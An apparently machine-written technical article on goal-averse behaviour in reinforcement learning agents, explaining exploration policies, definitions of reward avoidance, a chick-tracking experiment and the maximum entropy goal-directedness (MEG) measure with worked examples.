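# Goal-averse behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

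## Reward, value and exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to take actions that bring it reward. An agent is goal-averse when it chooses actions that lead away from reward more often than it would by choosing at random.

The simplest case of goal-averse behaviour is a walker on a line of 200 places, numbered from left to right, with food that never runs out at place 90. At each tick of a clock, the walker must move one place left or right, and 60 of every 100 moves take it away from the food. If it starts close by, it finds the food now and then, but over time it drifts towards the ends of the line and spends most of its time there. Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) call this kind of walk goal-averse in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, where they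 study similar walks with a numerical reward in place of the food.

### The walker's problem in formal terms

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the 200 places. The actions are what it can do, here step left or right. A reward function R(s) gives each state s a number, which for the walker is 1 at the food and 0 everywhere else. Transition probabilities describe where each action leads. Here, a step left always lands one place to the left. "Markov" refers to the assumption, stated in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023), that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A walker at place 100 therefore has the same prospects whether it has just left the food or has come from the far end.

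A policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The walker's 60/40 habit is a policy. Tossing a fair coin at every place is the uniform policy, which picks every available action with equal probability. The uniform policy is the neutral point between heading for reward and avoiding it.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

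G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one tick later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Schüler and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a meal ten ticks away counts for 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of a meal now. With γ at 0, the agent would consider only the current tick. Jensen offers three interpretations of γ. The agent may value near rewards more than distant ones. Or there may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the situation ends at each step, which would be 5% for the walker. Or γ may only be a way to make learning less noisy, an interpretation that best fits the common practice of testing trained agents without a discount.

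The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. Suppose three walkers start ten places from the food, with γ at 0.95. The 60/40 walker has an expected return of about 0.006, and one that tosses a fair coin has an expected return of 0.13. For a walker that goes straight to the food, then steps off it and back on for ever, the expected return is 6.14.

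No policy on this line does better than the last one, so it is an optimal policy and 6.14 is the optimal value of that place. The symbol for this is V*(s), the expected discounted reward from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on. Its companion Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent first takes action a, good or bad, and acts optimally afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

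Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V* of the next state)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

These are forms of the Bellman equation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains the underlying principle of building the solution to a long problem from the solutions to shorter ones. On the line, a wrong step delays every later meal by two ticks, one to make the mistake and one to undo it. When the agent is d places from the food, a step towards it is therefore worth exactly γ^d more than a step away. The difference is 0.95 right beside the food and less than 0.08 at fifty places.

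V* and Q* depend on the line, the food and the discount factor, not on how a given walker behaves. They are the same for the walker that seeks the food and the one that avoids it, so both walkers can be judged against them.

### Why a learning agent has to explore

So far we have taken the values as given, but a learning agent has to estimate them from what happens to it. The obvious method is greedy, which means always taking the action that looks best so far, but the agent then gathers evidence only about the actions it already favours. If there is a second, much larger store of food at place 180, a greedy walker that happens to find the one at place 90 first may never learn that the larger one exists.

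Jensen shows a mild form of this in a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without walking off a cliff. A greedy agent found the best route but did not learn the value of distant places it rarely or never visited. Jensen warns that in more complicated environments, greedy agents can easily settle on suboptimal behaviour. An agent therefore needs to try actions that look inferior, even though it earns less reward while doing so. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Because of it, an ordinary learner will sometimes step away from food, so a few such steps are not a sign of aversion.

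*MaxInfoRL* (2024), a paper on methods of exploration, names two strategies as among the most common. The ε-greedy policy follows the greedy choice most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all the actions, the best one included. With n actions, of which one is best, the probabilities come out as follows:

π(a|s) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the best action, and ε/n for each of the others

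*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes ε-greedy exploration as well known and simplistic. The method does not account for how much better the best action is than the others. A fixed ε also keeps wasting steps on random actions long after the agent has learned what it needs, so many designers reduce ε over time.

The Boltzmann policy does use the size of the difference. It weights each action by an exponential of its value:

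π(a|s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / [the sum of exp(β × Q*(s, b)) over all actions b]

In the ordinary form of the policy, β is zero or more. A large β makes the policy nearly greedy, and a small one makes the choice probabilities more even. Some authors use a temperature, equal to 1/β, instead. The table shows both policies for a walker at three distances from the food, with γ at 0.95.

| Places from the food | Q* of a step towards it | Q* of a step away | Chance of a step towards: ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Chance of a step towards: Boltzmann, β = 2 |
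|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.74 | 8.79 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 6.14 | 5.54 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The ε-greedy walker chooses the action it rates highest with the same probability everywhere, whereas the Boltzmann walker does so reliably near the food but chooses almost at random far out, where a wrong step loses little reward. The same difference appears when estimates are close together. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-action example, with ε at 0.1 and a temperature of 1, in which the estimated rewards change from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95. The ε-greedy probability of choosing the first action rises from 5% to 95%, while the Boltzmann probability rises only from 45% to 53%.

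In their ordinary form, ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration can stop an agent from pursuing reward, but they cannot make it avoid reward. At maximum exploration, when ε is 1, ε-greedy gives every action, including the best, a probability of 1/n. Boltzmann does the same when β is 0, because every exponential then equals 1. Under ε-greedy, the difference in probability between the best action and any other is 1 − ε, which is never negative. Under Boltzmann, an action with a higher value is always at least as likely as one with a lower value, because the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × the difference in value), which is at least 1 when β is zero or positive. Avoidance requires a modified policy, such as Boltzmann with a negative β or the ζ-greedy policy, which takes a non-optimal action with probability ζ.

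This argument has a gap because its guarantee assumes the policy uses Q*, while a real learner uses its current estimate of Q*. With ε at 0.1, a walker that has wrongly learned to rate the step away from the food as better will take that step 95 times in 100. The exploration rule is working correctly in this case, and the error is in the agent's learned values.

### Whose behaviour the agent learns about

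What an agent learns depends in part on which policy its values describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data, including its exploratory steps. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data generated by another. Jensen describes the two standard algorithms, which differ in a single term. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times an estimate for what comes next. SARSA, which is on-policy, uses the estimate for the next action the agent actually takes. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the estimate for the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Suppose the 60/40 walker never changes its habits and visits every place often enough for its estimates to settle. Ten places from the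 food, on-policy learning will arrive at a value of about 0.006, which is what this walker can expect. Off-policy learning will arrive at 6.14, the value of a direct walk to the food, which the walker may never have made. Both values are correct for the policies they describe, so an agent can evidently avoid reward while holding accurate estimates of how to get it.

Designers who start from an existing policy, such as those who fine-tune language models, often want the agent to gain reward without moving far from that policy. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is zero when the new policy matches the original, called the reference policy, and grows as the new policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely took.

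### Three senses of "goal"

Much of the field treats the goal as the reward that the designer wrote. Under this idea, known as the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The written reward can also miss what the designer had in mind. The overview's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined agent, which earns reward for each paper clip it makes and converts the world into a paper clip factory because nobody wrote down the constraints. In the terms "goal-directed" and "goal-averse", the goal is the reward as written, which for the walker is the food.

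Behaviour also tends towards some outcome, whatever anyone specified. Someone who knew nothing about the food and watched the 60/40 walker for long enough would say that it was heading for the ends of the line, and this would be a good prediction of where to find it tomorrow. A "goal" in this sense is a summary of where the steps lead, and it doesn't require a designer or anything in particular inside the walker.

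An agent may also represent an aim internally, meaning that some part of its machinery stands for an outcome and steers its choices towards it. The 60/40 walker doesn't need such a representation, because a biased coin and a signal for which side the food is on are enough to produce every step it takes. A different walker, starting to the right of the food, might have a map with a mark at the right-hand end of the line and head for the mark, and its path could look much the same. A third might compute V* correctly, find its peak at the food, and then take the lower-valued step.

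Reading the program would distinguish these three machines, and moving the food might, but the path alone would not. If the food were moved to place 195, beyond all three machines, the walker with the map would keep going right, towards it, while the other two would turn round.

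## What counts as avoiding reward

One can judge whether an agent avoids reward without knowing why it behaves as it does. This requires its policy, the values Q* and a baseline, which is the uniform policy. One can then compare the agent's choices with random choices, or the reward it collects with what a random agent collects. For a walker on a line with one store of food, both comparisons lead to the same conclusion, but in other environments they can lead to opposite conclusions.

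### Judging an agent by its choices

Schüler and colleagues judge avoidance by an agent's choices. They use two exploration policies that can make an agent avoid reward rather than just act randomly. The first, the ζ-greedy policy, takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ζ and a non-optimal one with probability ζ. Unlike ε-greedy, it excludes the optimal action when exploring, so an agent with ζ = 1 never takes it. The 60/40 walker has ζ = 0.6, which means it takes a non-optimal action 60% of the time.

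The second is the Boltzmann policy with β below zero. With a negative β, exp(β × Q*) shrinks as Q* grows, so the agent takes worse actions more often. When there are two actions, changing the sign of β swaps their probabilities, so a walker with β = −2 moves away from the food as often as one with β = 2 moves towards it. The first walker's aversion is strong beside the food and weakens with distance.

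The two policies are hard to compare because the ζ-greedy walker is equally averse everywhere, while the Boltzmann walker becomes less averse farther from the reward. Schüler and colleagues therefore choose β so that both walkers have the same probability of stepping away when they are next to the reward. For the 60/40 walker, this β is about −0.43. The Boltzmann walker then steps away with probability 0.60 next to the reward, 0.56 at ten places from it and 0.51 at fifty.

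The paper also gives a definition for the line that doesn't depend on either formula. A walk is goal-averse if, at every position on either side of the reward, the probability of stepping towards it is below 0.5. The paper explains this condition correctly in words but misprints the formula. For positions to the left of the reward, the printed formula requires the probability of stepping right, towards the reward, to be above 0.5. The misprint matters because the printed formula describes a possible walker, one that drifts right from every position regardless of where the reward is. A similar slip gives the uniform case as ζ < 0.5, when it should be ζ = 0.5.

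### The neutral point depends on the actions

On the line, ζ at 0.5 amounts to tossing a fair coin, but only because there are two actions and one of them is optimal. If k of n actions are optimal, the uniform policy picks an optimal one with probability k/n, so the neutral setting is

neutral ζ = 1 − k/n

Schüler and colleagues also use a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the agent can move up, down, left or right and stays put if it moves into a wall. If the reward lies up and to the right, two of the four moves bring the agent closer. If the reward is in the agent's own row or column, only one does. The same ζ then means different things in different squares:

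| Where the reward is | Optimal moves | Neutral ζ | Chance of an optimal move, uniform policy | Chance of an optimal move, ζ = 0.6 | Verdict at ζ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In another row and another column | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Goal-averse |
| In the same row or column | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Goal-directed |

An agent with ζ = 0.6 is therefore goal-averse in 361 squares of this grid and goal-directed in 38, including every square next to the reward.

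The agent counts as goal-directed in the reward's row or column, even though it moves away from the reward more often than towards it. Ignoring walls, three of the four moves there lead away, so a random walker would move away 75% of the time, while this agent does so only 60% of the time. Without the comparison with chance, a random walker would count as averse wherever most moves lead away from the reward.

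For the same reason, ζ = 0.5 is not quite neutral on the grid. In those 38 squares, the single optimal move has probability 0.5, twice what it would have under random choice. Schüler and colleagues point out this imbalance and accept it because they can move from directed to averse behaviour by changing only ζ. The Boltzmann policy avoids the problem because it is uniform at β = 0 however many actions there are. When β is negative, the best actions get less than their uniform share in any state where the actions differ in value.

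### Judging an agent by its results

Another definition uses the agent's return rather than its individual choices. An agent avoids reward if its expected return is lower than that of the uniform policy from the same starting point. The 60/40 walker meets this definition because its expected return is far lower than the coin-tosser's. The return minimiser is the extreme case, the policy with the lowest possible expected return.

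The two definitions give different results in a small example. An agent must choose between actions A and B. B ends the episode with a reward of +1. A leads to a second choice, between rewards of +5 and −10. Rewards are not discounted.

An agent that acts optimally after choosing A gets 5, so Q* is 5 for A and 1 for B. An agent that always takes the lowest-Q* action therefore takes B and collects +1. It never reaches the second choice, where it would have taken the −10. A random agent takes B half the time and otherwise gets +5 or −10 with equal probability, so on average it gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2.5) = −0.75.

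| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | A | +5 | 5 |
| Always the lowest Q* (ζ = 1) | B | never reached | 1 |
| ζ-greedy, ζ = 0.9 | A with probability 0.1 | +5 with probability 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Uniform (ζ = 0.5) | A with probability 0.5 | +5 with probability 0.5 | −0.75 |
| ζ-greedy, ζ = 0.6 | A with probability 0.4 | +5 with probability 0.4 | −1 |
| Return minimiser | A | −10 | −10 |

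The agent whose choices are most averse therefore gets a higher return than a random agent. Its return is also far higher than that of the return minimiser, which starts with the optimal action because only that action can lead to the −10. As ζ rises from 0.5, the return first falls below chance, then starts to rise at about 0.63 and exceeds chance beyond about 0.77. A Boltzmann policy with negative β shows the same pattern, with an expected return of −2.3 at β = −0.1 and +0.8 at β = −1.

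This happens because Q* assumes optimal choices later on, which an averse agent won't make. If the agent will choose at random at the second step, A is worth −2.5, less than B. A ranks first under Q* but last when later choices are random, so the two definitions give different results. Where the two rankings match in every state, an agent that is averse everywhere, by either of the two policies, can't have a higher expected return than the random agent. The rankings match on the line because being closer to the food is better whether the walker then seeks it or moves at random.

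To find the lowest possible return, an agent has to plan for its own later bad choices. The return minimiser does this with the Bellman equation turned upside down, passing back the smallest value at each step where the optimal agent passes back the largest. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give an equation that covers both, along with everything in between. With no preference among the actions to begin with, it reads:

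V = (1/β) × log [the average over actions of exp(β × (reward + V of what comes next))]

V approaches the value of the best action as β goes to infinity, the plain average as β goes to zero, and the value of the worst action as β goes to minus infinity. Ortega and Braun use negative values of β for an opponent's moves in a game. If the agent's own choices get a negative β instead, the agent plays against itself. With β at −1 for both choices in the example, the second choice is worth about −9.3, so the agent takes A with a probability above 0.9999. A Boltzmann policy over Q* with the same β takes A less than 2% of the time. Both agents favour the action with the lower estimated value, but only the first agent's estimates account for how it will choose next.

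Schüler and colleagues use "goal-averse" to describe an agent's choices. Such choices commonly lead to a return below chance, but the definition doesn't require one. The term is also less alarming than it sounds, since an agent can be as goal-averse as possible and still not reach the worst outcomes.

### When the way to the food leads away from it

On the line and the grid, "away from reward" can simply mean farther from the food, because every step that increases that distance also has a lower Q*. But distance is only a proxy for value, and an experiment on chicks shows that it can be a very poor one.

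Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put forty hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. Whenever the chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for twenty of them, and half as far as the chick for the other twenty, the controls.

Suppose one of the first twenty chicks stands 20 cm from the cup. If it walks 5 cm towards the cup, the cup moves 10 cm away and the gap grows to 25 cm. If it walks 5 cm away, the cup moves 10 cm towards it and the gap shrinks to 15 cm. To eat, the chick has to walk 20 cm away from the cup. A control chick at the same distance has to walk 40 cm, which is further than usual, but it can walk straight towards the food.

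Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half all the visible surroundings moved with it. The control chicks reached the food in 99% of trials when only the cup moved and 94% when everything did. The other chicks reached it in 35% and 22% of trials. Five of the ten chicks in the hardest condition never reached the food in four consecutive trials, even from the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup. Most of the unsuccessful chicks spent their trials running after the food and driving it away.

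On the last day Hershberger turned the tracking mechanism off, and the same chicks reached a stationary cup in 97% to 100% of trials, so they still wanted food and still knew how to walk to it.

In Markov decision process terms, the state here includes the positions of both chick and cup, and the step away from the cup has the higher Q*. A chick that chases the cup more often than it backs off is choosing the lower-valued action more often than chance, so it is goal-averse. Hershberger recorded whole trials rather than single steps, so nobody can calculate ζ for these birds, but "persistently chased the food cup away" fairly describes a ζ above 0.5. The behaviour is goal-averse in the technical sense, even though it came from eagerness to get at the food.

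One bird in the hardest condition, Chick No. 3, succeeded in all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, looking over the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape fixed above the cup appeared straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. When it looked down too soon, it chased the cup like the others. An observer who measured only movement relative to the cup would have concluded that this was the only chick avoiding food.

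Hershberger compares the task in which only the cup moved to a detour problem, in which an animal must go round a barrier to reach food on the other side. He explains the failures by proposing that animals act to control what they see. On his account, a chick steps so as to make the food look larger, but in this runway every such step made it look smaller. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, a later modelling paper on similar self-defeating behaviour, cites the chicks among several cases that researchers attribute to a conflict between two learning systems, one that ties responses to signals of food and one that learns which actions bring reward. Under both explanations, the chicks were trying to reach the food.

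### Indifference and incompetence

Several other kinds of agent also pass up reward, and each needs its own test. The simplest is the indifferent agent, whose choices don't depend on reward. One example is the walker in the misprinted formula, which drifts right from every position. Someone who watched it on only one side of the food would conclude that it was avoiding the food (on the right) or looking for it (on the left).

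One way to distinguish a goal-averse agent from an indifferent one is to change the sign of the reward, for example by replacing the food with a mild electric shock worth −1. The indifferent walker keeps drifting right, whereas a walker that is goal-averse by policy turns around and heads for the shock once its values are recomputed.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, build this test into a measure of intelligence. They start from an older proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter, which adds up an agent's expected total reward across all suitable computable environments, giving more weight to those that shorter programs can produce. Alexander and Hutter allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward's sign is reversed. They choose the programming language so that both members of a pair have equal weight.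 An agent that blindly repeats one action may earn 0.3 in some environment, but it loses 0.3 in the mirror image, so its total score is zero. An agent that consistently collects punishment scores below zero. A signed version of MEG, a measure of how well a utility function predicts an agent's choices, also gives avoidance a negative score.

However, a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses the term self-dual for agents whose actions stay the same when rewards and punishments are swapped. Agents that ignore reward are self-dual, but so is an agent that seeks an extreme total reward with no preference between positive and negative. Both score zero under a suitably symmetric measure, even though the second agent's actions depend heavily on reward.

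Incompetence is easier to distinguish from aversion than it may seem. A student who guesses every answer on a true-false test of twenty questions will get about ten right, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all twenty wrong. Alexander and Hutter remark that getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right, and they quote Socrates, in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, as saying that an ignorant person who tries to lie will often tell the truth by accident. Similarly, Ortega and Braun interpret a high β as drawing many options and keeping the best, and a strongly negative β as drawing just as many and keeping the worst.

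Alexander and Hutter decline to say whether an agent with a large negative score is stupid or clever. They accept both the signed score as a measure of performance and its absolute value as a measure of how consistently the agent can push its reward to an extreme in either direction. They also mention a charitable reading, that such an agent wants punishment and is good at getting it. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour also have to consider that the agent may instead be "anti-rational", meaning that it has the ordinary reward and reliably picks the worst action for it.

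This applies to ignorant agents but not to mistaken ones, which can be consistently wrong. A walker with wrongly learned values is one example, and the chicks that ran the wrong way are another. Performance well below chance shows that something in the agent is sensitive to where the reward is, but not that the agent is deliberately using that information or would keep avoiding the reward if someone corrected the mistake.

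### Risk aversion

A risk-averse agent may turn down the action with the higher average reward. Suppose one action yields a single meal for certain and another yields three meals or none, with equal chances. The averages are 1 and 1.5 meals. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an agent ignores how widely the outcomes vary. A risk-averse agent may take the certain meal every time. Since that action has the lower Q*, the agent would count as goal-averse here under the definition by choices, with ζ at 1.

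The label is misleading because, if the gamble is replaced with one and a half meals for certain, the risk-averse agent switches to the larger portion while the goal-averse agent still takes the smaller one.

Ortega and Braun note that the parameter β in their equation can also express attitudes to risk. If β is −1 at the point where chance decides the outcome, the gamble is worth −log(½ × e⁰ + ½ × e⁻³), or about 0.64 meals, which is less than the certain meal. The agent acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, and takes the best action on that assumption. A goal-averse agent instead has a negative β at the point where it makes its own choice. It can correctly estimate the gamble at 1.5 meals and turn it down because that is more than the certain meal.

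An agent may also choose B in the earlier example out of caution. B is the better option for any agent that expects to pick the −10 by mistake more than about 27% of the time. Q* does not account for such mistakes.

### Stopping at good enough

Some agents pass up reward because they have enough of it. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for stopping a search at the first option that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that inspects its options in random order and accepts or rejects each one based on its value and an aspiration level. They test it on a million options whose values are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The best option is worth about 1, and one picked at random is worth a third on average. A simpler rule than theirs, accepting the first option worth at least 0.5, would average 0.74 and require looking at only three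 or four options.

A satisficer's choices also pass the test, provided that it inspects actions in random order. If four of ten actions are good enough and one of those is the best, the satisficer takes the best action a quarter of the time, while a random agent takes it a tenth of the time. If the satisficer always inspected the actions in the same order, it might settle for the same decent one every time and never take the best. Under the strict definition of ζ-greedy, it would then have ζ = 1, because the ζ-greedy policy only separates optimal from non-optimal actions and treats the second best the same as the worst. With more than two actions, it is safer to compare the average Q* of the actions an agent takes with the average Q* of all the actions available to it. A satisficer that settles for decent actions has an average above that of all available actions, while an averse agent has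 one below it.

An aspiration-based agent tries to achieve exactly the expected return its designer sets as a target. Designers hope that an agent that doesn't maximise return will do less damage when the written reward poorly reflects what people want. In the A/B example, an agent with a target of 2 could take A a quarter of the time, followed by the +5, and B the rest of the time. It averages 2, far above the −0.75 of a random agent, but takes the optimal action at the first choice less often than chance. It is therefore goal-averse at that choice by one definition but not by the other.

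Suppose an aspiration-based agent has a target of three meals, ignores discounting and subtracts each meal from the target as it eats. It approaches the food until it has eaten three meals, then stays away because a fourth would exceed the target. A satisficer with a target of at least three meals would have no reason to leave. An observer who arrived after the third meal would see the aspiration-based agent avoid food as steadily as the 60/40 walker does. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to watch from the start, while the aspiration-based agent was still short of its target.

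## Measuring how strongly an agent avoids a goal

Comparing an agent with random play shows whether it avoids reward, but not how strongly. The most developed scale for this is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure the pursuit of goals. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares how well an agent's actions are predicted by assuming they depend on a given utility function and by guessing at random. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and for a reinforcement learning agent this can be the total reward.

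Avoidance makes an agent predictable too, so MEG can detect it, although the basic version doesn't distinguish it from pursuit.

### From a utility function to a score

To calculate MEG, one first fixes a utility function and finds every level of expected utility that a policy can attain, from worst to best. For each level, one finds the policy that attains it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. One then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. Finally, one subtracts the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

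MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process the model policies are Boltzmann policies, one for each β from minus infinity to plus infinity. The whole calculation then fits on one line:

MEG = max over β of E_π [ the sum over decisions of ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here E_π is an average over the agent's own behaviour, π_β is the model policy and n is the number of actions. A uniform policy scores 0. The highest possible score is log n summed over all decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores.

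For a sequence of decisions, the model policies use values from a recursion of the same form as Ortega and Braun's equation, rather than Q*. A model agent with a negative β therefore takes its own later bad choices into account.

The best β can be found by repeating a simple step:

β ← β + α × (expected utility of the agent − expected utility of the model policy)

The number α sets the step size. Each step raises β if the agent does better than the model policy and lowers it if the agent does worse. The search settles when the two have the same expected utility. The prediction score has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

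Fitting β also stops the score from depending on the units of utility. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and β is fixed at 1. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the average prediction score is −0.13. Doubling both utilities raises the score to −0.018, which makes the mouse look more goal-directed even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

### The same mouse in both directions

MacDermott and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse makes one move and either gets the cheese (+1) or doesn't (−1). Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The model policy moves towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each move with probability 0.5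 gives an average of −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19.

If the mouse instead moves away with probability 0.8, its expected utility is −0.6. The search starts at β = 0, where the model policy's expected utility is 0. With α = 1, β moves to −0.60, then −0.66, then −0.68, and settles at −ln 2, where the model policy also moves away with probability 0.8. The average log-probability and MEG are again −0.50 and 0.19.

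| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best β | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten choices by the 80/20 mouse, whether it mostly approaches or mostly avoids the goal, typically favour the fitted policy over the random one by about 7 to 1. Weak aversion takes more choices to detect. A mouse that moves away 60% of the time, like the walker on the line, would need to make about 96 choices to provide as much evidence.

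### The signed version, and an asymmetry

MacDermott and colleagues accept that a policy that minimises utility can be just as goal-directed as one that maximises it, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. Consistent failure, as in the true-false test, can be as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For people who would rather call such a policy negatively goal-directed, they suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of the agent's expected utility minus that of the uniform policy. They use the unsigned measure themselves, for simplicity.

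The signed version needs almost no extra work. If the search starts at β = 0, where the model policy is uniform, the direction of the search's first step gives the sign.

Because that sign depends on expected utility, signed MEG follows the definition of avoidance by results, not the one by choices. In the A/B example, the agent that always takes the action with the lowest Q* scores about +0.06.

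The corridor example also makes pursuit and avoidance look more symmetrical than they usually are. Suppose a mouse chooses among four doors and only one has cheese behind it. If the mouse always chooses that door, its MEG is ln 4, or 1.39. If it never does, the best model policy spreads its choices evenly over the other three doors, and MEG is ln(4/3), or 0.29. With a hundred doors, the scores are 4.61 and 0.01. Missing the cheese provides little evidence of avoidance when most doors have none behind them, so an agent that perfectly avoids a rare reward can still have a low negative score. MacDermott and colleagues' proof reflects this, because it guarantees the maximum score to a utility-minimising policy only if no other policy does equally badly.

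### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its chosen move. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square.

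"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. It calculates maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the environment's reward and for an unknown utility function learned by a small neural network. In the unknown case, the search adjusts both the utility function and β and can stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound.

| ε | MEG, environment reward | MEG, unknown utility |
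|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As expected, both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, but the first drop is surprisingly large. An optimal policy scores 37.8 for the environment's reward, and this falls to 2.4 when 10% of its actions are random. This is probably because Boltzmann policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while an ε-greedy agent acts randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a ζ-greedy avoider, which is equally averse everywhere, would fit the model policies less well than a Boltzmann avoider.

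The other experiment widened the goal from one square to two, three and four. With respect to the environment's reward, the optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the general fall to the goal becoming easier, which lets more policies do well and makes success weaker evidence of optimisation. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

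Neither ε-greedy nor optimal policies are designed to avoid reward, so these experiments don't show how MEG behaves for an agent that is. The slight rise at ε = 0.9 may reflect accidental goal-averse behaviour. An agent that heads for a goal beside a cliff and otherwise moves at random might earn less than one that moves entirely at random, and its β would then be negative. This is a guess, because the published scores are unsigned and β isn't reported. A search that stopped too early could also explain the rise.

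### Where the score can mislead

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If the variables leave out what an agent is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low. Hershberger's chicks would get a negative signed score if the utility function counted meals, but a positive one if it counted steps towards the cup.

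MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent can affect a final variable only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate variable, under the best-fitting utility function, is at least as high as its score for the final one. For example, if a walker can affect its meals only through where it stands, an observer who records its positions and ignores its meals will not underestimate how strongly the walker pursues a goal. But the observer won't learn from the score alone that the walker's behaviour had anything to do with food.

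Calculating MEG also requires running policies in the environment, because the search uses the expected utility of each model policy. A recording of an agent's behaviour isn't enough, and the calculation may be impractical in large environments.

The score also reflects only the situations that the agent gets into. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first step takes them to different regions. This is a particular problem when measuring avoidance, because an agent that successfully avoids a goal leaves the places where its choices affect its reward. Once the 60/40 walker is at the right-hand end of the line, 110 places from the food, with a hundred ticks left, no step can affect its reward. Every model policy with a finite β then gives both directions equal probability, so the walker's steps add no evidence however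 consistently it stays away. An experimenter could put the walker back beside the food from time to time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing agents under such interventions but leave this to future work.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a maze without cheese, where every policy is as good at getting cheese as wandering at random, so MEG is 0 for every policy. They object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This objection is weak because MEG measures evidence, and behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the agent is pursuing cheese.

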